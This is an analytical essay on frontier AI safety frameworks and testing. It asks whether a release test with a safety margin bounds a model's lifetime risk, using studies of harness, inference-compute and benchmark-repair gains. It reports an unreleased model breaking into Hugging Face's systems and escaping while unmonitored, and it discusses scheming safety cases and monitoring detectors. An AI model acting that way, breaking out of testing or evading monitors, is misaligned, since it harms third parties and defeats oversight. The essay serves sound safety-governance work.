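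Lawmakers differ on where one model ends and the next begins. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that distillation and merging make this boundary hard to draw. It therefore starts a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a huge body of data, and counts every later change by the provider as part of the same model. Several releases with different weights can then form one long-lived generation, which is broader than the definition used here. To offset this, the guidelines require providers of the riskiest models to assess risk continuously throughout the lifecycle, so the test at first release does not have to cover the whole lifecycle.

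According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, outsiders who modify a model take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The copy with its protections removed would normally fall below the threshold too, so its maker would not owe the Commission a new assessment. Yet a modification that uses little compute can have a large effect on the hazard. The guidelines are not legally binding.

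New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, explicitly covered distilled models. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says this version requires a transparency report before or at the deployment of each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. In the analogy, a substantial modification is therefore a new birth that needs its own entry at age zero, whereas under the Commission's guidelines the same modification by the same developer would be treated as the existing model getting older.

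## The case for relying on a release test with a safety margin

A release test alone can't give a model's total risk over its service life, but a developer may not need that total. The safety margin is how far the model's test result falls below the level a dangerous task requires. If the margin is so large that nothing likely to happen in the next few months would eliminate it, the developer can treat the hazard as negligible for those months without knowing its exact value, and test again when they are over.

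In the product formula, a safety margin replaces an estimate of A with an upper limit on the hazard. If a model below the threshold causes at most 0.0001 severe events per million tasks, and people run 100 million tasks before the next test, the expected total for that period is at most 0.01, however the hazard varies below the limit. This calculation depends on the amount of use, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not take it into account. It classes a model that reaches none of the company's danger levels as an acceptable risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to severe harm. That reasoning treats the hazard as roughly zero, so the expected total stays near zero however much people use the model. If the hazard below the threshold is small but not zero, a very popular model could accumulate a fair amount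 of risk.

### Why a margin might be enough

The argument starts from the fact that the model's weights are frozen, so only outside changes can raise its hazard. A developer can track many of these changes, since many new prompting methods and agent tools appear in public papers and software. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff monitor the field for new elicitation techniques and revise their tests as needed.

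Testers can also make the test harder than ordinary use, which builds part of the margin into the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) assumed that users might find jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's refusals) and that thieves might steal the weights. It therefore required staff to test versions of the model without safety training, fine-tuned at a minimum to follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse. An average customer in the first week gets much less out of a model than such a tester does, so a demanding test at release may show what ordinary users will get out of it several months later.

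Testing for an easier skill adds margin too. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To rule that out, Anthropic considered it sufficient to show that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails at these tasks is unlikely to be able to do the whole job. Once models pass the easier test, it can no longer rule out the threshold, and Anthropic planned to start testing for the threshold itself at that point.

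Finally, the margin only has to last until the next test. The period and cohort tables for men aged 65 barely differed after three years, because large gaps take decades of drift to build up. Enhancements may well change AI models faster than human mortality changes, but a six-month projection has less time to go wrong than one of several years, and the people who made it find out sooner how wrong it was.

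### How Anthropic's 2025 policy worked

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from May 2025 until the company replaced it in February 2026, attached an explicit time limit to the test result.

The policy had two stages of testing. Staff first made a preliminary assessment, of existing models as well as new ones, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

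- a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky fields
- six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods

Effective compute measures a gain in performance by the extra training compute that would have produced it. A fourfold rise means the new model does as well on the relevant tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, whether the gain came from more hardware or better algorithms.

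Only the second condition takes an unchanged model's age into account. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. Six months with little progress therefore counted the same as six months with a breakthrough in agent software.

Once a model met either condition, Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive testing and make the resulting decision within about a month. Staff had to identify the most likely routes to serious harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that people with realistic resources couldn't draw those skills out of it. They also had to forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of testing began.

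The model passed if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group. The margin therefore covered expected improvements in methods such a group could use, but not surprising advances or techniques that need a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information.

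Anthropic also left a safety margin in case someone made the model cross a threshold, either by modifying it through the company's own fine-tuning products or by stealing it in the months after testing and modifying it. In a footnote, the company acknowledges that estimating these effects is "very difficult given the state of research today". In another, it calls the forecasts informal and says it aims to improve them "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they could not yet be relied on for this in 2025.

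This procedure is a short cohort projection attached to a release test. The tester observes a model generation at age zero, then projects its risk over about the next six months using assumed rates. ONS does the same for people over many decades and publishes high and low variants, whereas Anthropic's policy asked only for informal estimates. But a developer that writes down its forecast can compare it with the next round of tests after six months instead of waiting a lifetime.

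In a hypothetical example, the danger threshold is a score of 100 and a model scores 60 at release, which leaves a margin of 40 points. Enhancements add 5 points a month. The next test begins after six months and takes another month, so the margin must cover seven months of enhancements, or 35 points. The model therefore passes. If enhancements added 8 points a month, the model would reach the threshold after five months, a month before the next test began.

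At 5 points a month, the model would reach 100 in month eight. The release test doesn't have to predict this, because testers return in month six. They find a score of 90, which leaves a margin of 10, far less than the 35 they need for another round. Under the policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and move to stronger safeguards. This way, a series of short projections can cover a long service life, as long as each new test comes before the old margin runs out.

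The same margin often had to cover newer models too. A successor with slightly less than four times the effective compute needed no comprehensive test until the six months had passed. If that much extra training adds 15 points in the example, the required margin rises from 35 to 50, which is more than the 40 available. For models that tested just below a threshold, the policy let the responsible executive limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

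### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds its margin into the pass mark. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an alert threshold below each level to flag a model that may reach that level before the next full assessment. In the example, a company that expects a gain of 35 points between assessments would set the alert threshold at 65.

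According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models the company develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level too. In life-table terms, this uses one generation's rate at age zero as the estimate for generations born soon afterwards. The assumption is reasonable only if successive models improve at a steady pace, without a sudden jump.

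In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind used early warning tests with alert thresholds and said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly. The April 2026 version ties the full assessment to a new frontier model's first external deployment. After each round of post-training for later versions of the model, staff check whether capabilities have risen materially, and they repeat the full assessment if the rise could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. The 2026 framework also adds lower "tracked" capability levels for significant risks that fall short of the critical ones, including one for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances).

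Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is so fast that the buffer no longer looks adequate. It may also update a threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges the model to be still far from the critical level. That may be sensible, since the first estimate could have been too cautious. But a model that reaches the threshold has used up the margin its developer set in advance, and outsiders then depend on the developer's judgement of how far the model is from the critical level.

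### OpenAI's framework and the events of 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework relies less on the passage of time and calls for new tests when the conditions of deployment change significantly, such as when OpenAI allows fine-tuning, publishes the weights or adds major features. Distilled or fine-tuned descendants of a model below the danger threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in capability. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, and allows for this uncertainty in its assessments.

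| Framework | What leads to a new full assessment | Allowance for later gains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of enhancements | Informal forecast to the next round, plus headroom for theft and fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain | Alert threshold below the critical level |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain | Demanding elicitation, with the result treated as a lower bound |

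OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May to meet new legal requirements, kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. By August, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. In response, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework and a broader approach that would extend beyond it.

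In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to revise the rules before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it while the revision was still under way. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had also underestimated what the other model, the one that escaped, could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not monitoring that model.

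Both cases involve new models that their developer misjudged, and neither involves an old model that became more dangerous as tools improved. They are strong evidence against treating one generation's result as proof that the next is safe, but weaker evidence against relying on a safety margin for frozen weights. They also show that a model can do harm before it has any release test. Service life here includes use inside the company, so the Hugging Face model was already in service.

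OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier and added continuous ones. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability level. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, using roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity they monitor. This monitoring observes a model's behaviour as it runs, so it depends less on a forecast. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

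### How long does a safety case stay valid?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model could cause such harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and sufficient situational awareness, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

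Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they recommend that reviewers obtain a justification for how long a safety case remains valid. They point out that situational awareness and some of the traits that underlie stealth make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to add abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold. The reviewers want the case to include a description of the observed behaviour that would show it had lapsed.

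This complaint is stronger than a general worry about progress because commercial effort pushes towards the threshold, whereas a demographer projecting mortality can at least assume that nobody is trying to raise it. Past rates of gain may therefore be a poor guide if a company decides to concentrate on these skills. A defender of margins can reply that the developer knows its own plans and can retest whenever it adds such a skill. Google DeepMind's rule about material gains in later versions roughly follows this approach. The approach works less well when a customer adds long-term memory or new tools to the existing version, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case covered the model with such additions or only the bare model.

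The reviewers also question where Google DeepMind set its threshold. They cite two failures of ordinary software that got through normal controls without any stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a trading error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. If severe harm doesn't require expert stealth, a model could be far from the threshold and still be dangerous. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion minimum for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeded it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, so it is unclear how much this matters for actual releases.

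### What companies have promised

How reliable a safety margin is depends on the schedule for the next test, and few companies have published such a schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. On frequency of testing, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework scored 100 per cent because it specified both a time interval and a change in compute. The Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent for retesting every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less.

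The top score for later enhancements was even lower, at 50 per cent. It went to Anthropic and Microsoft, which promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months. Seven companies again scored 10 per cent or less. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for tracking changes in risk outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation, which are the changes that matter when the weights are frozen.

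The grades apply only to written commitments. A company could test every month without promising to, or promise to and not do it, and the graders acknowledge that they didn't judge the quality of the promised processes. Low scores therefore don't prove that margins are too thin, but they do mean that outsiders who read a release test often can't tell how long its margin has to last, so they can't check whether it is wide enough.

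### When outside testers have only a few weeks

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get little time with a model. Suppose a team gets the hypothetical model to score 60 in three weeks, but could have got it to 72 in three months. The margin below the threshold then appears to be 40 points but is really 28, and the 35 points of expected gains would take the model over the threshold before the next test was complete. Because a rushed test makes a model look safer, the margin should be larger when evaluators have less time.

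Because the weights are frozen, outside testers can keep working on the same model after release, and whatever they find applies to every copy in service. This partly makes up for the short testing period before launch. Companies could also bring evaluators in earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If such arrangements become permanent, the few weeks before a launch will matter less.

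### When nobody can act on the next test

More frequent testing helps only if someone can respond to a bad result. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, limit access to it or withdraw it. Anthropic's policy provided for withdrawal in the unlikely event that the company couldn't put adequate interim protections in place.

None of this applies to a stolen copy, or to one whose weights the developer has published. In the example, the model crosses the threshold in month eight. A hosted copy would have stronger safeguards by then, but a copy on somebody else's computer would not. For that copy, a test in month six could only warn people. Anthropic's policy acknowledged that its safeguard tests might be impossible to pass for a model with public weights, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily. The margin for a stolen or published copy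 has to last as long as anybody can run it, so the developer still needs a forecast for the whole service life.

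## The case that a release test is only a lower bound

Many researchers doubt that a release test can support a forecast for a model's whole service life. They regard the score as a lower bound on what the model can do, and expect users to eventually discover how much more it can do. A testing team has a few people and a few weeks, while users may number in the millions, keep the model for years and have strong reasons to make it work better for them.

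In the product formula, this is the claim that A, the ratio of the average hazard over the service life to the hazard at release, is well above 1. But the argument is about what a model can do, so it implies a rising hazard only if safeguards and outside defences don't improve at the same time.

### Early proposals for repeated testing

The best-known example comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for abilities like this, which a model already has but nobody has discovered. They add that a model might one day use newer models as tools, which a test at release can't include. They recommend "continuous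 deployment review", in which the developer keeps reassessing a model in service and can restrict or withdraw it at any time.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed that developers regularly repeat a lightweight version of the risk assessment, for example every three months, to take account of new enhancement techniques. That is twice as often as Anthropic's later six-month rule. If the first assessment found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty about future enhancements, the developer would monitor the model with particular care for a period such as 12 months before it could class the model as posing no severe risk.

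The 12-month period is long enough only if most unpleasant surprises come early in a model's life, and one of the paper's own examples suggests that they don't. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. That discovery was harmless, but a dangerous one could take just as long.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of response to a model that turns out to be dangerous in service: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use it, removing features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. Programs that run the model as an autonomous agent used to stall several minutes into each hour, and now they work. Start-ups sell them to the public,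 and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the limit, except for approved customers such as emergency services. The framework doesn't cover models with public weights.

This argument relied on examples, which showed that people could get more out of an old model, but not how much more.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues, whose five types of post-training enhancement appeared earlier, tried to put a number on it. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a general-knowledge test are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training compute would have bought the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

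1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their cases is verification, a method for maths word problems. A model writes 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to predict which are correct. For each new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, and the one the copy rates highest becomes the answer. A model with about 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) did better with this method than a 175-billion-parameter model did without it, although the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain is therefore more than 26, since even 26 times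 the compute was not enough to reach p*.

The fine-tuning used 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), at about 200 per solution. That is 0.05 per cent of the 300 billion used in the original training. But each answer now takes about 200 times as much compute as before, because it requires 100 solutions and 100 ratings.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Running cost, as multiple of original | Changes the answering model's weights? |
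|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 | No |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 | No |
| Verification | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 | No |
| Toolformer, which adds a calculator, search engine and other tools | From 1 (no gain) to over 20 | 0.1% | 1 | Yes |
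| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 | Yes |

Most of the gains in the survey were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold. A typical enhancement alone would therefore have exceeded Anthropic's fourfold trigger for retesting, if it had worked across a whole field of risk. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 0.01 per cent is $5,000. Far more organisations can afford that than can train a frontier model.

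The numbers should be treated with some caution. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on results from other papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks on which their method did well. A high figure can also mean that extra training compute helps little with the task, rather than that the enhancement helps a lot. One extrapolation, for a maths model that also took a majority vote among its answers, was 1,200,000, which is not credible. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting was smaller when the team recalculated it with data from more recent models.

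These figures also measure gains that developers now make before release. Developers train models to follow instructions and to reason step by step, so a release test in 2026 already includes the effect of both. To find out how much a recent model can still improve after release, someone has to test the same weights again later.

### New software around old weights

METR has done this with two commercial coding agents. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally runs models in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex, which they optimised for their own models, so one might expect METR's figures to be too low.

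METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, published in February 2026, found that these two scaffolds did not clearly outperform ReAct and Triframe. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, changing only the scaffold and keeping the tasks and token budget the same. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier checks on other models.

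Other researchers have found large gains by having an AI agent repeatedly rewrite the software around a model and keeping the versions that score best. This software, usually called a harness, includes the prompts, tools, memory and the program that runs the model. *SIA* (2026) used this method on gpt-oss-120b, nine months after OpenAI published its weights. *MemoHarness* (2026) used GPT-5.3-Codex, then five months old, and *HarnessX* (2026) tried several models. The weights stayed fixed in every row of this table.

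| Paper | Model | Task set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SIA*, May 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | LawBench (legal questions) | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| *SIA*, May 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | Speeding up a piece of code (reward) | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| *HarnessX*, June 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 53.0% | 97.0% |
| *HarnessX*, June 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 23.6% | 41.8% |
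| *MemoHarness*, July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| *MemoHarness*, July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | FinanceAgent (financial analysis) | 60.0% | 76.7% |

Across all its models and task sets, *HarnessX* improved 14 of 15 combinations, by 14.5 points on average.

These results and METR's can both be right, partly because they had different starting points. The 13.5 per cent on LawBench came from the first scaffold that *SIA*'s agent wrote, and no serious tester would have stopped there. METR started from scaffolds that already worked well. *HarnessX* also found that the weakest model consistently gained the most, because it had more faults that better software could fix.

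Another part of the gain comes from fitting the harness to the test. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) notes that some of these methods search for a better harness on benchmark tasks and then report the score on tasks from the same benchmark. The paper divides a gain into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder, and treats the remainder as an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to other tasks. Some fitting may be realistic when assessing safety, though, because a criminal who only wants to break into one kind of system doesn't need a harness that works for anything else.

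Strong models can still score much lower in the wrong software. *The Harness Effect* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Claude Opus scored 42 per cent on the CORE-Bench benchmark with a minimal scaffold and 78 per cent in Claude Code. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, in which the choice of scaffold changed one model's score by as much as 28 points. METR's result is good evidence that its own scaffolds are adequate for its own tasks, but it doesn't show that any reasonable scaffold is adequate for any task.

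### More computation for the same task

A tester also has to decide when to stop a model that hasn't finished. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular examined this choice in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. They gave models from November 2025 and earlier far larger budgets than usual, and AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones.

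McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same scaffold and prompts. They recorded the point in each run at which the model first got the answer right, so the scores at small and large budgets come from the same runs, and only the amount of computation differs between them.

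| Task set | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

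Models vary widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The method may also exaggerate the gain a little, because an agent that knew its budget was small might have submitted an answer sooner. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Hackers usually get such feedback automatically, because they can tell whether a break-in worked, while people who ask difficult factual questions usually don't get it.

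The small gains on the two software sets depend on the starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the same two sets when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Tests that allow 7 or 16 million tokens already capture most of this improvement, which tests capped at 1 million miss.

Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, which are often the most worrying. AISI has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also calculates a stricter time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million.

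Not all of this is evidence that the hazard rises with age. An average attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A criminal could have paid that on the day of release. If the release test used a smaller budget, its estimate of h(0, c) was already too low, and A may still be 1. A tester can correct that error by spending more, but not the error from a high A, which comes from things that haven't happened yet.

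The price of computation does affect A. Suppose that each doubling of the token budget adds 4 points to a model's success rate on some attack, and that the price per token halves every year. For an attacker who spends the same amount per attempt, the success rate then rises 4 points a year, even if the weights are frozen and nobody invents anything. AISI notes more generally that capabilities that are prohibitively expensive today may become affordable later.

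### When the test itself improves

A score can also rise because the evaluator repaired or replaced the test. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, increasing the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes on the new set, up from 138. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this had little to do with the rise. When it ran three other models on the new tasks in the old and new software, the results were nearly identical.

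GPT-5 had not changed, and nobody had found a better way to use it, so the new figure is a better estimate of the same quantity. A demographer who finds unregistered death certificates would likewise revise the death rate without concluding that people have become frailer.

Some revisions lower the estimates. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35 and 57 per cent of their time horizons on the new tasks. The estimates also depend on how METR fits a curve to the results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. So "lower bound" fairly describes a list of tasks that testers have seen a model complete, but not a statistic estimated from that list, which can be too high.

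Errors in a test can hide much of a model's ability. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath test, found errors in 43 per cent of the problems in the first version's three easier tiers and 40 per cent of those in Tier 4, the hardest. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35 per cent to about 72.5 per cent after the errors were corrected. That rise is larger than almost any in the harness experiments, and it came entirely from the corrections.

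A test also can't measure later improvement if its hardest tasks are already easy for the model. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber set, even with only 2.5 million tokens.

### Do the gains level off?

Davidson and colleagues themselves expected diminishing returns. Two enhancements that each give a fivefold gain probably don't give a 25-fold gain together, and some tricks, such as majority voting, may work only once. If there is a limit to what people can get from a given set of weights, a developer could in principle set the safety margin just above it.

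For agent software, the re-tests partly support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for the same models in different harnesses on a software benchmark. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6 to 53.6, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6. Newer models seem to depend less on the harness, but they also have less room to improve on this benchmark. The 28-point differences on GAIA suggest that the range can widen on other tasks.

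A limit on what the software around a model (its harness) can do also matters less when the weights are public, because the developer can't prevent anyone from training the model further. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proposes switching from improving the harness to training the model, depending on which kinds of failure remain. In *SIA*, gpt-oss-120b reached 50.0 per cent on LawBench with frozen weights and 70.1 per cent when the researchers also trained it further.

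Whether more computation keeps improving a model's results depends on the field. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. Each extra point requires multiplying the budget by a constant factor, so gains get steadily more expensive, but this is a weak limit while prices are falling.

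Faulty problems may partly explain why mathematics once looked like a clear case of levelling off. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted every problem that it solved at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimates that this count would never reach half of the problems, even with unlimited runs. Those runs used the version of FrontierMath that contained errors. If about 40 per cent of its problems were faulty, the highest attainable score was around 60 per cent, so the number of sound problems may have limited the count as well as GPT-5's ability.

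### Do they carry over to dangerous tasks?

Better scores on legal questions or household simulations may be weak evidence about a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Toolformer's calculator improved its arithmetic, but its translation tool didn't significantly improve its translation. This objection weakens the evidence from most of the harness papers, which didn't test dangerous capabilities.

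It fails for cyberattacks, where AISI tested the dangerous skill directly and found some of the most persistent gains. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or slow. By that reasoning, a person trying to make a biological weapon should gain less, because the model can't check a laboratory procedure by itself. The HealthBench results are consistent with this, but giving medical advice is a poor stand-in for laboratory work, and none of these re-tests covers biological weapons. A developer therefore has good reason to keep a wider margin for cyber risks, but the case for a narrower one in biology is still mostly theoretical.

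### Can testers anticipate them?

If testers try hard enough at release, users may later find little that the testers missed. METR's comparison of scaffolds is the best evidence for this. Two companies with a strong commercial interest in better agents had produced nothing that beat METR's simple general-purpose scaffolds on its tasks.

Epoch AI had a similar result with GPT-5 Pro in 2025. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 6 of 48 problems in OpenAI's web app and 6 in Epoch AI's own scaffold. Some of the problems differed, so the two runs together solved 8. A second attempt raised the score more than a different scaffold did. A tester can buy both extra attempts and extra tokens at release. Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running into the limit, according to the change log for its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

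A tester in 2020 with unlimited money could have run GPT-3 a million times without thinking of chain-of-thought prompting. Evaluators can add a forecast, as METR did in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, which aggressively extrapolates the time horizon over the next six months. But that forecast is about the models that come next, and METR says it cannot rule out a break in the trend.

So the re-tests support a limited version of the lower-bound argument. Many release scores are too low, often by a lot, but much of the shortfall comes from small budgets, weak scaffolds and faulty tests, all of which the tester could have fixed at the time. There is much less evidence that later inventions add a great deal to a recent, well-tested model.

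None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle the question. That experiment would keep the weights, the tasks and the money spent per attempt the same, and compare the best public methods at release with the best a year later. *MemoHarness* comes fairly close, but it started from a basic harness rather than the best one available in February 2026. The experiment also gets harder as models age. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new task set, partly because some of the others were no longer available to the public. Researchers could begin with models whose weights are published, since those remain available.

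## The case that lifetime risk can be lower than a release test suggests

The harm a frozen model causes per task can fall even as people learn to get more out of the model. A cyberattack needs a vulnerable target as well as a capable model, and the target's owner can fix the vulnerability. Developers can also strengthen the safeguards around old weights. Such changes could bring A below 1 in the product formula. N also shrinks if users leave for a newer model sooner than the developer expected, regardless of how the hazard changes.

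Suppose that in the year after a model's release, better tools double its hazard and better defences cut it by 70 per cent. At the end of the year, the hazard is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of its level at release.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching a fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Any rule meant to keep a fixed ability away from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, must therefore cover more and more people, and Toner expects it to become both invasive and ineffective.

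Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a dangerous ability, and it ends when models with that ability are widely available. In that time, governments and companies could build defensive software with the best available models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures only as a sketch. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their most capable models private for a while, and evaluators can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

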